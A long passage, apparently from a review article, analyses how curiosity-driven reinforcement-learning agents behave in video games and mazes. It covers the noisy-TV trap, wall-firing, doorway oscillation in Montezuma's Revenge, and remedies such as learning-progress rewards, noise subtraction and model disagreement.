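[H(RND) − H(random)] + [H(min) − H(random)]

If an agent playing at random sees little, a novelty-seeking agent can see much more and a surprise-minimizing agent only slightly less, so the two differences add up to a positive score. If the random agent already meets constant disruption, the score is negative, as in Tetris (−10.4). Among the Atari games listed, Berzerk scored 14.3 and Gravitar 4.3, but Space Invaders scored −8.3 and Assault −45.6.

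Given these numbers, the designer explanation seems too broad, because people also designed Tetris and Space Invaders, and both were hugely popular. The factor that matters is whether playing well leads to more variety than playing badly, as it does in Mario but not in Tetris. Berseth and colleagues' measure doesn't use the score, so it could in principle predict which games a curious agent will play badly, but their comparison of Atari games covers only entropy and doesn't test that prediction.

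Suppose Breakout's designers had subtracted a point for each broken brick instead of adding one. A curiosity-only agent never receives the score as reward, so nothing in its training would change except the digits on the screen. It would still learn to break bricks, but Breakout would now count as one of its worst games. Its high score in the real game therefore reflects how the designers chose to count points and is not evidence that the agent is trying to score points.

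### Agreement with human play

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* compares agents' behavior with people's, as well as measuring game score, across three Atari games and Minecraft. The researchers shrank each screen to 8 × 8 cells in four shades of gray. They then measured human similarity as the number of distinct screens that both the agent and human players visited, divided by the number that either visited. Input entropy, the measure closest to what a novelty-seeking agent pursues, correlated at 0.54 with game score and 0.89 with human similarity. Game score and human similarity correlated at 0.67.

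Agents that see a wide range of things tend to visit the same screens as people, more reliably than they score points. This does not mean that people judged their play to be humanlike, and two players can visit the same screens for different reasons. The 26 combinations of agent and game also include agents that did nothing, which came last on every measure and so raise all the correlations. The three task-free measures' correlations with score also vary by game. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout, from 0.22 to 0.61 in Seaquest, and from 0 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge.

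In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues had 24 adults and 26 children play a modified version of Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game, for up to 20 minutes without showing them a score or explaining any objective. They then counted the achievements each player unlocked. Adults did better than agents trained on either of two intrinsic rewards, one built on RND. Those agents also did worse on most measures than an agent trained on the achievements. Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance.

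Human players who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy and more empowerment, or control over what happened. Information gain, which is closer to prediction-error curiosity, was not linked to achievements. The researchers suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter do nothing. The sample is small, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had already played Minecraft, so they may have known how tools such as the pickaxe work without needing curiosity to find out.

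### Curious play as preparation for a task

Two studies from 2026 tested whether curious play helps with a later task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards. Each agent explored without a task while a world model learned from its experience, and a separate policy then used that model to pursue the task. In Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, plain prediction error was among the strongest rewards. The best method reached 51% of the performance of an agent trained on the task from the start. This is an easier test than measuring the curious agent's own score, because the second policy can ignore the behavior that the intrinsic reward encouraged.

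Harder games weaken the agreement further. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) says that curiosity can replace game rewards in Atari but is not enough to complete Game Boy games such as Pokémon. Agents rewarded for screens unlike any they had seen earlier in the episode often settled on one trajectory leading to a single high-reward event, such as entering a new map. That is a step towards finishing Pokémon, but a player also has to win battles, use items and talk to characters.

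The researchers therefore used curious play to find interesting moments. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, wrote guides to the games from the clips with the highest reward. With these guides, the model's task completion improved by 22% on some games and fell by 30% in the worst case.

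## A television with a remote control in a maze

The noisy-TV problem is named after a television that switches to a random channel whenever someone presses the remote control. An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps earning reward no matter how many times it presses, so it has a reason to stay at the television.

Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the problem in the games of their 54-environment study, so they tested for it in a 3D maze of nine rooms, built with the Unity game engine. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which is the only extrinsic reward in the maze.

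Agents trained on the goal reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, so they had no reward to learn from. When the researchers added prediction-error curiosity, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, but with long enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

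Later papers describe the problem in stronger terms. Hou and colleagues, for example, write that an agent driven by a naive intrinsic reward "gets stuck" at the noise and fails to explore. The Unity maze experiment doesn't show that a curious agent will watch television forever, though other experiments come closer to showing this. The maze paper reports how well the agents reached the goal, not how long they spent pressing the remote.

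These agents were rewarded for reaching a goal as well as for curiosity, so they had a reason to leave the television. Suppose each press of the remote earns a reward of 0.005 and the discount factor is 0.99. Pressing forever is worth 0.5, while a reward of 1 at a goal 50 steps away is worth about 0.61, so an agent that has learned where the goal is should leave. Only the unexplored parts of the maze can draw a curiosity-only agent away, and those become familiar. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly the television attracts an agent with no task.

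### The value of ten channels

Suppose the television has ten equally likely channels. A perfect predictor gives each a probability of 1/10, so the surprisal of every press of the remote is −log(1/10) = log 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits). The average surprisal, called the entropy, is therefore also 2.30 nats, and more training can't lower it because the predictor's probabilities are already correct.

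Squared error leads to the same problem. If the channel is written as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the channel that comes on and a 0 for the others, the best prediction is 0.1 in every place. The error is then 0.9² = 0.81 for the channel that comes on and 0.1² = 0.01 for each of the other nine, for a total of 0.9 per press.

With n channels, the surprisal is log n, which grows without limit, while the squared error is 1 − 1/n, which never reaches 1. In a real agent, the squared error also depends on how different the channels look to the feature network, so two channels that look very different can give a larger reward than ten that look alike. Burda and colleagues write that the agent will seek the transitions with the highest entropy, but with the squared error they used, it should seek those with the highest variance.

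The reward from a learnable corridor soon falls below the reward from the television. If the corridor gives 5 nats per step on the first pass and that amount halves on each later pass, it gives less than the television by the third pass and almost nothing by the tenth.

An agent can get more total reward by staying at the television even when another place currently offers more per step. At γ = 0.99, pressing the remote forever gives a discounted return of about 230 nats. Suppose an unexplored room 50 steps away would yield 5 nats per step for 20 steps, more than twice the television's rate. An agent that visits the room and then returns to the television gets about 55 nats from the room and 69 from its later presses, a total of 124, so it should stay where it is. The round trip includes 100 steps through familiar ground that give no reward, and the room's novelty runs out after 20 steps,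 whereas the television stays novel.

### Why it matters who changes the channel

Noise doesn't trap an agent just by being there. If every step carried the same amount of noise whatever the agent did, the noise would add the same amount to the value of every action and the policy would have no reason to change. To attract the agent, noise has to be something it can get more of, either by going where the noise is or by triggering it. (Sticky actions, which make a game sometimes repeat the previous move, are closer to noise that is everywhere, although a repeated move matters more in some places than in others.)

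ICM's features can ignore a television that flickers by itself, because the flicker doesn't help guess which action the agent took. With a remote control, a change of channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button. To detect the change, the features have to register which channel was on before and which came on after. The world model must then predict the features of the new channel, which it can't do because the channel is random. The features still track the effects of the agent's actions, as intended, but those effects now include noise.

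Any tool with unpredictable results could take the television's place, including a laser that an agent can fire at walls.

### Curiosity-only agents with a noise button

*RIDE* tried a noisy television in a grid world in 2020. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) was a more systematic follow-up that tested several kinds of curiosity in several environments.

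The researchers began with MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms and doors. They changed the "done" action, which normally had no effect, so that it replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random values. The agents received extrinsic and intrinsic rewards with equal weight. The researchers counted the different states each agent visited over training. With the noise available, agents rewarded for raw prediction error visited far fewer states, and RND agents also did poorly.

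The researchers trained agents on intrinsic reward alone in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, so these tests are more relevant to curiosity-only agents than the Unity maze is. They added an action that replaced the next frame with small grey photographs. This action always sent the game the same move, so an agent that kept choosing it more or less stopped playing. Without the action, RND and ICM did better than an agent that predicted pixels. With it, both lost that advantage and fell well behind the method the researchers had designed to resist noise.

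Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unplanned trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car around a maze, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Driving off the side of the screen and back again moves the banks to new positions. In a video of a curiosity-only agent with ICM's features, the car keeps leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. As further evidence, the researchers measured how much of the maze the car covered in an average episode. Coverage rose early in training and then fell.

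*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, compared this coverage with the game score. As coverage dropped sharply, the score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Anyone judging the agent by its score would have concluded that it was learning to play well. When the researchers modified the agent to discount noise, it explored more of the maze but scored lower.

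Atari games are deterministic, so the new bank positions presumably depend on something in the console's memory that the screen doesn't show. The agent still can't predict them any better than if they were random.

### Noisy rooms and recolored floors

More recent experiments separate noise that an agent can only approach from noise that it can trigger. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) put noise in one room of a four-room maze. There, one number in the agent's observation changed at random on every step. The agent couldn't influence the number, but it could choose whether to enter the room.

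RND agents spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as agents trained with SGCRL, a method that pursues a single goal and has no novelty bonus. This difference between methods doesn't show how much the noise itself attracted the RND agents. Measuring that would require comparing their time in the same room with the noise on and off. The RND agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, and they still reached it most of the time. Their success rate was 90% without noise and fell by about 11% with it, while SGCRL's was 98% without noise and fell by about 8%.

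The researchers also divided the maze into cells, counting each combination of position and noise value in the noisy room as a separate cell. RND agents visited 91% of these cells and SGCRL agents 36%. Much of the RND agents' coverage consisted of the same room with different noise values.

A method can also seem resistant to noise because the test is easy. According to *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, agents trained with C-TeC covered every cell of a 256 × 256 grid that included a noisy region. C-TeC learns to match each moment with what followed it, and noise redrawn at every step doesn't help it make those matches, so there is good reason to expect it to resist the noise. But no other method was tested on this grid, so the result doesn't show how strongly the noisy region attracts agents.

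In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested agents that received no task reward and could trigger noise themselves. The "drop" action, which had no other use, randomly changed the colors of the floor in two MiniGrid tasks and the color of an orb in a third. As with the remote control, the agent controlled when the colors changed but not what they changed to. The researchers counted how often each agent happened to complete the task, for example by reaching the last of seven rooms. With the noise, RND, ICM and three other methods fell to almost no successes in all three tasks, while two methods based on disagreement between world models kept succeeding throughout training.

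The effect was weaker in a puzzle where a robot arm presses buttons on a 3 × 3 board. Pressing the center button gave the arm a random new appearance. RND still reached most of the button patterns it had reached without noise, and ICM reached moderately fewer than it had without noise. One likely reason is that pressing the center button is also a useful move. An agent that presses it to see new colors also changes the puzzle, while an agent that keeps choosing "drop" in MiniGrid makes no progress.

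### Subtracting the noise

One remedy is to estimate how much of the error is noise and pay the agent only for the rest. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave the world model a second output, which predicts how much the next observation varies. If e² is the squared prediction error and σ² the predicted variance, the intrinsic reward is:

r = e² − ησ²

The number η sets how much to subtract. To learn σ², the model minimizes e²/σ² + λ log σ². Predicting a larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so in an ideal case σ² settles at the average squared error divided by λ. For the television with ten channels, the average squared error is 0.9. With λ and η both equal to 1, the predicted variance is also 0.9 and the average reward for pressing the remote is zero.

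More generally, the agent still receives a fraction 1 − η/λ of the original reward for noise, so the method's effect depends on η and λ. In Super Mario Bros. with η = 2, setting λ to 10 should leave noise with 80% of its reward. The agent reached a distance of 1,092 without the noise button but only 451 with it. With λ at 1, noise should give a negative reward, and the agent reached 616 without the button and 715 with it. The stronger subtraction kept the button from reducing the agent's distance, but the agent didn't get as far when there was no button. We would expect this if the model sometimes classifies things it hasn't learned yet as noise.

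In MiniGrid, with η at 1, the agent visited 100 states without noise and 92 with noise when λ was 0.1, but 85 and 5 when λ was 1. The ideal formula gives noise no reward at λ = 1, so the predicted variance must have been too low. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that MiniGrid's sparse observations made the network tend not to predict uncertainty. They also warn that its variance estimates may be unreliable in places unlike any it has trained on, which a curious agent spends much of its time seeking out.

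The estimate also takes time to learn. Hou and colleagues compared rewards on pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 was always followed by the same 0 and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Noise subtraction took about 400 training steps to bring the reward for both kinds of pair down to zero. Until then, the two kinds gave different rewards, and an agent would have favored the random ones for a while.

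### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's older remedy is to reward learning progress, but whether this works depends on how one measures improvement. The simplest version compares the model's error on a step before and after training on it. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a coin that lands on 1, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the result, to 0.55. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent gets a reward of 0.0475. The model is no better at predicting the next toss, but the agent will get about the same reward for that toss and every later one. This is only about a fifth of the reward it would get for raw prediction error, but it continues indefinitely, while a fully learned corridor gives no reward.

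Bhaskara and Wang tested this version in a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the border. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the world model's average error on the learnable half, over five runs:

| How the agent chose where to go | Final error |
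|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, shown the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| RND, shown only the position | 2.22 |
| Error minus a learned baseline | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicted "half black, half white" for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for raw prediction error had therefore gathered nothing useful about the learnable half. It had stopped going there within the first few thousand steps. This is much closer to a permanent trap than the Unity maze was, and these agents had no goal to draw them away.

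The two RND results differ because the networks received different inputs. An RND agent that saw the pixels found a new pattern on every visit to the random half, but one that saw only its position ran out of new positions. Someone can limit the input this way only if they already know which part of the observation is noise.

One-step learning progress did much better than raw prediction error but worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in a reward based on a single observation. The small reward that the agent keeps getting from the coin may also contribute. Random movement is also hard to beat in an open grid, where an agent can easily wander out of the noisy half.

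Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain after training, and subtracts this prediction from the current error. If the critic's estimate for a random cell is too low, the agent keeps returning to that cell, and each visit provides another example for correcting the estimate. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement and 95% for an agent given the true noise level. Bhaskara and Wang have only tested the method in this grid.

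Hou and colleagues avoid the coin's small rewards in a different way. Their world model makes its prediction before it trains on the new observation. A second network estimates the error that the previous version of the model would have made, and the reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two errors. For a coin toss this difference averages about zero, because a model that has already learned the odds gets no better at predicting new tosses.

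The agents trained on intrinsic reward alone in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 possible states. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, choosing to stand idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The learning-progress agent covered the most states in both, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. The other methods lost coverage in the noisy versions, most of all when idling triggered the noise. The best result without noise was 1,276 states, by a different method, so the noise didn't reduce the learning-progress agent's coverage.

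Their simulated car makes the cost of resisting noise easier to see. These are the shares of the car's possible states that agents covered, with and without an action that triggers random observations:

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ICM-style features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
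| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but three other methods in the full comparison covered more than 89% of the states without noise. Noise subtraction did badly both with and without noise. This weakens the case for noise subtraction, although the researchers were testing it as a rival to their own method, and its results depend heavily on its settings.

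Rewarding learning progress also has weaknesses. A skill that shows no improvement for a long time looks the same as noise, so the agent may give up on it too early. If the model forgets what it has learned, the agent could also be rewarded repeatedly for relearning the same thing.

### Asking several models

The other common remedy is to reward the agent for disagreement among several world models trained on the same experience. In a new room, their predictions differ because each model has had little data. For the television, they should all end up predicting a probability of 0.1 for each channel, so the disagreement disappears even though every press still produces a prediction error.

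Joseph and colleagues describe such methods as immune to the noise "by construction", and their results in MiniGrid are consistent with that. But disagreement lost a third of its coverage in the car experiment. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that it withstood the noise in MiniGrid but not reliably in the video games. In Mario, it did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. They suggest that the method fails when the noise contains a very large number of new images. The models' predictions of noise agree only once the models have learned its average, which may not happen in a finite amount of training.

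### Variety and control

A remote with ten numbered buttons gives the agent as many channels as the random remote, but lets it choose which one comes on. Empowerment, the measure of control, is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for the numbered remote. For the random one it is at most 0.76 bits, because the agent decides only whether to press. Prediction-error curiosity ranks the two in the opposite order, because once the world model has learned the buttons, the random remote still gives as much reward as before and the numbered one gives none.

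In the Crafter study by Lidayan and colleagues, the children and adults who did best had more of both variety and control. That doesn't show which they preferred, because they never had to choose one over the other, as they would with the two remotes.

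## A laser gadget in a maze: firing at walls instead of exploring

Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze to see whether it would distract a curious agent. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues found a similar distraction by accident in *Episodic Curiosity Through Reachability* (2018), while testing their own exploration method in DeepMind Lab, a simulator of first-person 3D mazes. Its nine standard actions let an agent move, turn, sidestep and fire a laser-like gadget. The gadget is useless for exploring a maze, but earlier researchers had left it in because an agent that doesn't need it can ignore it.

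The simulator generated a maze with a new layout and wall textures for every episode. The agent saw small color images, and its policy had no recurrent memory to keep track of where it had been. Training lasted 20 million steps, or about 11,000 episodes of 1,800 steps each. Each step repeated the chosen action for four frames. The researchers ran each method ten times. Every method used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, either alone or with an added exploration reward.

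Researchers first noticed the firing in levels where the agent earned 10 points for each goal it reached. Agents with ICM's prediction-error reward learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition. This description comes from watching the agents, not from counting shots, and videos are on the *episodic curiosity* project page. Despite the firing, these agents didn't score lower than agents with no curiosity reward. Where goals were far from the start, ICM agents averaged 11.2 points and plain PPO agents averaged 8.6, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

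### Less ground than an agent with no curiosity

The result was much worse for curiosity when the researchers removed the goal reward. They divided the maze into cells and scored each agent by how many different cells it visited in an episode. For reference, they also trained an "oracle" that received this score as its reward, using position data that the other agents didn't have. They then repeated the experiment without the fire action:

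| Agent | Area score with firing | Area score without firing |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 72 | 87 |
| Plain PPO, no curiosity | 191 | 217 |
| Savinov and colleagues' memory-based method | 475 | 492 |
| Oracle | 796 | 795 |

Plain PPO had nothing to learn from here, so its actions should have stayed close to random. The ICM agent covered 38% as much ground as plain PPO. Its score varied by about 2 between runs and plain PPO's by about 12, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

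The ICM agent's coverage rose early in training and then fell. Savinov and colleagues write that ICM exhausts its curiosity very quickly. Once the world model can predict what walking down a corridor usually looks like, most of the remaining reward comes from whatever it still predicts badly. *RIDE* reports a similar drop in randomly generated grid mazes, where ICM's average reward fell to very low values early in training.

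The peak also means that how good the agent looks depends on when training stops. The researchers worry that on a real task, an ICM agent might pass its peak before it finds the first task reward, and then explore too little to ever find it.

### Staying close to the walls

Firing explains little of the shortfall. An agent that picks among nine actions at random fires about once in nine steps, so removing that action gives it 12.5% more steps for moving. Without the firing action, plain PPO's score rose by 14%, about as expected. ICM's score rose by 21%, but ICM still covered only 40% as much ground as plain PPO.

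In the videos without firing, the ICM agent tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suggest that the agent can change its view most when it is close to a wall, which increases the prediction error on each step. Suppose a step moves the agent 25 centimeters. Half a meter from a wall, one step forward doubles the apparent size of the wall's pattern. Five meters away, the same step enlarges the pattern by only about 5%, so the world model has much less change to predict.

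The researchers call this a hypothesis and didn't test it. A simple test would be to repeat the experiment with plain walls, which should give the agent less reason to stay near them.

### Hard to predict without being random

Unlike the television's channels, the gadget's effects need not be random. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) write in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that predicting the result of firing at a wall should be possible in theory, but is too hard in practice because it apparently requires a deeper knowledge of physics than a standard agent has.

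Suppose a shot produces one of ten equally common patterns of light, depending on the exact distance and angle to the wall. A model that could calculate both from the image would predict the pattern every time. A model that couldn't would have an average squared error of 0.9, the same as for a television that shows one of ten channels at random. With that second model, the agent would get the same reward from the gadget as from the television, although only the gadget's reward would disappear with a better model.

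The agent may also have been unable to tell whether its next shot would work, because the researchers removed the on-screen display, which presumably showed the ammunition count. They didn't report the world model's error on firing, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from difficult physics.

The agent's own action causes the flash on the wall, just as it causes a change of channel, so the features that Pathak and colleagues designed for ICM don't filter the flash out.

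Rewarding learning progress or subtracting the noise should still help, because both depend on how the model's error behaves rather than on whether the world is random. But an agent trained either way would also give up on a gadget that a larger model could have learned to predict.

### Novelty as distance in steps

Savinov and colleagues' own method treats an observation as novel only if reaching it would take more than a few steps from anything the agent remembers from the current episode. It doesn't predict future observations, so it doesn't matter how hard the flash is to predict. The view just after a shot is one step from the view just before it, so firing soon stops earning a reward. The same goes for changing the channel on a television.

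To estimate these distances, the researchers train a network on pairs of images from the same episode. It learns to output a value near 1 for images at most five steps apart and near 0 for images much further apart. The agent stores up to 200 past observations, and the network compares each new observation with all of them. If c is the 90th percentile of the results, the reward is:

b = α(0.5 − c)

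The constant α sets the size of the reward. A view far from everything in memory earns up to 0.5α, while a familiar one brings a penalty of up to 0.5α. The agent stores an observation only when its reward is positive. The researchers use the 90th percentile rather than the maximum, which a single mistake by the network could distort. A full memory therefore has to contain about 20 views of the same wall before that wall counts as familiar, so an agent could still collect some reward by firing at it before the reward turned negative.

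Replacing 0.5 with 1 keeps the reward from going negative, which the researchers prefer when episodes can end early. They did this for an ant-like robot whose episodes ended if its body got too low or too high. That creates a survival bonus, so they also trained a robot that received 1 for every step. It lasted longer than a robot acting at random but hardly moved, with an area score of 1.7 compared with the random robot's 1.4. The robot with the memory-based reward scored 5.0, so the survival bonus alone doesn't explain why it moved.

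The method assumes that the number of steps is a good measure of novelty. *Reachability for Exploration* (2020), a review of the paper, questions this with an example from Super Mario. Jumping to hit a block produces something distinctive in a few actions, while running right takes many actions and may show nothing interesting. An agent rewarded for distance in steps could therefore neglect a switch with an important but immediate effect.

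The method also depends on the network judging distance well. When the researchers used a network trained in a single room with unchanging textures, the agent's area score in the maze fell from 475 to 43, below even ICM's. With a network trained on all 30 levels of a standard DeepMind Lab collection, the agent scored 348. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, trained a network of this kind in a spiral maze and found that it recognized nearby places but couldn't tell most of the others apart. Their replacement estimates the distance itself and rewards the agent for how far it is from the nearest remembered state. In their grid-world tests, which included a task reward, Savinov and colleagues' method still did relatively well.

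Savinov and colleagues also tested resistance to real randomness by covering a quarter of the agent's view with random pictures or noise, in levels with a goal reward. Across ten versions, each averaged over 30 runs, the memory-based method always scored higher than plain PPO, and ICM always scored lower than plain PPO. The margins were often small. On the easier level, plain PPO's score fell from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6. Plain PPO has no curiosity reward to draw it toward the randomness, so the randomness must also have made the task harder to learn, and attraction can't account for all of ICM's losses.

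### Has anyone else seen it?

The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the rival, memory-based method, and some care went into making it fair. The paper's version of ICM matched the published results in a Doom maze, and every method was tuned on the same DeepMind Lab level. But the Doom maze had no fire action. The tuning level also had a goal reward, so ICM's settings were chosen for a mixture of goal and curiosity rewards and then used for curiosity alone. The memory-based method had the same disadvantage and still did well.

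No one seems to have published an independent replication of the wall-firing. The code that Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues released for *Episodic Curiosity Through Reachability* (2019) includes plain PPO, two versions of the memory-based method and the oracle, but not ICM, the agent that fired at walls, so anyone checking the result would have to rebuild that agent. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) also tested ICM in DeepMind Lab, but its agents collected apples for reward, so it can't show what curiosity does alone.

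Evidence for the broader failure to explore is stronger. Several groups have trained prediction-error agents in simulators built from scans of real buildings, with no gadget to fire, and found that they explored badly. *Learning Navigation Subroutines from Egocentric Videos* (2019) reports that its curious agent learned to rotate on the spot because turning brings new parts of the building into view, which makes the next image harder to predict than moving forward does. The agent didn't need to see to keep turning, so its policy learned to ignore the image.

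*An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman, 2020) compared a reward for prediction error with rewards for visiting new places, seeing new areas, and learning to predict unseen views. Prediction error came last in both sets of buildings. All the agents had first learned to imitate efficient routes, yet in the larger buildings the curious agent ended up worse than the best agent trained by imitation alone. The researchers think this is probably because the agent sees only a small part of the building at a time. The result resembles the one in DeepMind Lab, where adding curiosity also reduced exploration.

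*Remember to be Curious* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It trained ICM agents in scanned homes without any task reward, and the agents ended up spinning in place or stuck against walls and other surfaces. The paper attributes this to the world model's lack of lasting memory. ICM's model learns what buildings generally look like but keeps no record of the one the agent is in, so a view the agent turned away from seconds ago can produce a large prediction error again.

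To test this, they replaced the model with a 3D reconstruction built from the agent's observations during the episode. Agents explored much more widely when the reconstruction kept everything, but stayed near their starting area when it kept only the last 64 frames. This is good evidence that forgetting limits exploration. The comparison with ICM is weaker evidence, because the researchers also changed the reward to a fixed amount for any view whose error passed a threshold.

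Forgetting might also help explain why Savinov and colleagues' agent stayed near the walls. The textures changed every episode, so ICM's model couldn't learn them in advance, and it kept no record of the ones the agent had just seen.

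## Montezuma's Revenge: room boundaries and dangerous objects

In the RND paper of October 2018, Burda and colleagues report that an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. An agent rewarded by RND explored most of the first level, but then kept returning to the objects most likely to kill it. OpenAI had expected curiosity to lead an agent from room to room and object to object because, unlike the mazes in which agents fired at walls, the game has the same rooms every time and very little in them is random.

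### Two agents that differ in what they predict

The researchers made the two agents as alike as they could. The RND agent's network predicts the frozen network's output for an observation it receives as input. The dynamics-based agent predicts that output for the next observation, using the current observation and the action. The researchers kept everything else the same, including the rescaling of rewards and the intrinsic return that continues past "game over". They expected the agents to behave similarly except where the dynamics-based agent could get reward from randomness in the game.

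Neither was a curiosity-only agent. Both also received the game score, clipped to between −1 and 1 and, by default, given twice the weight of the intrinsic reward. These are the average scores at the end of training in four of the six games they tried:

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND and game score | 8,152 | 8,666 | −3 | 1,859 |
| Dynamics error and game score | 400 | 33 | 0 | 1,712 |
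| Game score only | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 6,464 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, picking up the first key is worth 100 points and opening a door is worth 300, so a score of 400 fits an agent that left the first room and got little further. That score is less than a sixth of what the same learning algorithm scored without a curiosity bonus, which suggests that the bonus hurt performance. But that baseline is unreliable, because *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the same game settings and reports an average of only 29 for the algorithm without a bonus.

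Burda and colleagues found the oscillation by analyzing what the agent did at the end of training, and saw similar behavior in Pitfall! and Private Eye. They don't say how often the agent crossed between the rooms. But in Venture, which also has rooms that fill the screen when the player enters them, the dynamics agent did nearly as well as the RND agent.

### How a doorway becomes unpredictable

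The researchers added randomness to the controls of the nearly deterministic game by using sticky actions. At each step, there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent had chosen. Atari researchers use this setting to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves.

Suppose the character has been walking right and is one step from the edge of the room. For simplicity, suppose also that each choice involves a single random draw.

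1. The agent chooses to turn back to the left.
2. With probability 0.75, the game carries out that choice. The next frame shows the same room, with the character a few pixels further left.
3. With probability 0.25, the game repeats the last move. The character takes another step to the right, and the next frame shows a different room.
4. Whichever room it is in, the character is still next to the boundary, so the agent can turn around and set up the same gamble again.

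The world model can learn how often the game repeats the previous action instead of following the new one, but it can't predict when this will happen. If the agent had kept walking right, this wouldn't have mattered, because it would have moved right either way. The randomness affects the outcome only when the agent changes its action, so an agent that keeps reversing direction faces more unpredictable outcomes. A doorway and the agent's own controls were enough to create this unpredictability, whereas in the Unity maze researchers had to add a television and a remote control.

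But an agent can reverse direction anywhere, so why at a doorway? Let D be the distance between the features of the two possible next frames. The best prediction is a weighted average of the two, and the expected squared error is:

0.75 × 0.25 × D² ≈ 0.19 D²

The two outcomes differ by a few pixels in the middle of a room, but by the whole screen at the boundary. If this difference, D, is 20 times larger at the boundary, the reward is 400 times larger because it grows with the square of D. If the reward were surprisal instead, both places would give the same average of about 0.81 bits, because the odds are the same. An RND agent gets almost no reward from the doorway, since it has seen both sides thousands of times.

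Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, study a formal version of the same choice. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring one day, and at startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The other keeps a display running with random digits and colors whose odds the agent already knows. An agent that maximizes surprisal always picks the display, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the agent maximizes its reward perfectly, so it shows which mode earns the most reward but not which one a trained agent would choose. The behavior at the doorway is some evidence that training can lead to the same choice.

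### Why the August study saw no trap

Two months earlier, Burda and colleagues had seen no such trap in the games of their 54-environment study. Their list of game settings includes repeating each chosen action for four frames, but not sticky actions. Without sticky actions, a step at a doorway always has the same result, which the world model can learn. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) observes more generally that the major advances in exploration had come in noise-free settings such as video games.

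The August study also includes a small experiment that combined curiosity with the game score in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents averaged 2,505 points with curiosity and 1,783 without, and one run reached 10 rooms. Sticky actions may not explain the gap between that 2,505 and the dynamics agent's 400, because the experiments also differed in training length and in the weight given to curiosity. The August agents trained on 100 million frames, compared with nearly two billion for the dynamics agent, and curiosity had a hundredth of the score's weight instead of half. With so little weight on curiosity, even an endless source of prediction error might not have distracted them from the score.

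*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) provides a much better comparison. It tests BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity method that rewards an agent for errors in predicting a learned encoding of future observations. The agents played Montezuma's Revenge with and without sticky actions, and with and without the game score, and the researchers counted the rooms each agent found. Without sticky actions, BYOL-Explore did as well as the noise-resistant version introduced in the paper. With sticky actions and no game score, it "instantly flatlines". Adding the score helped only marginally.

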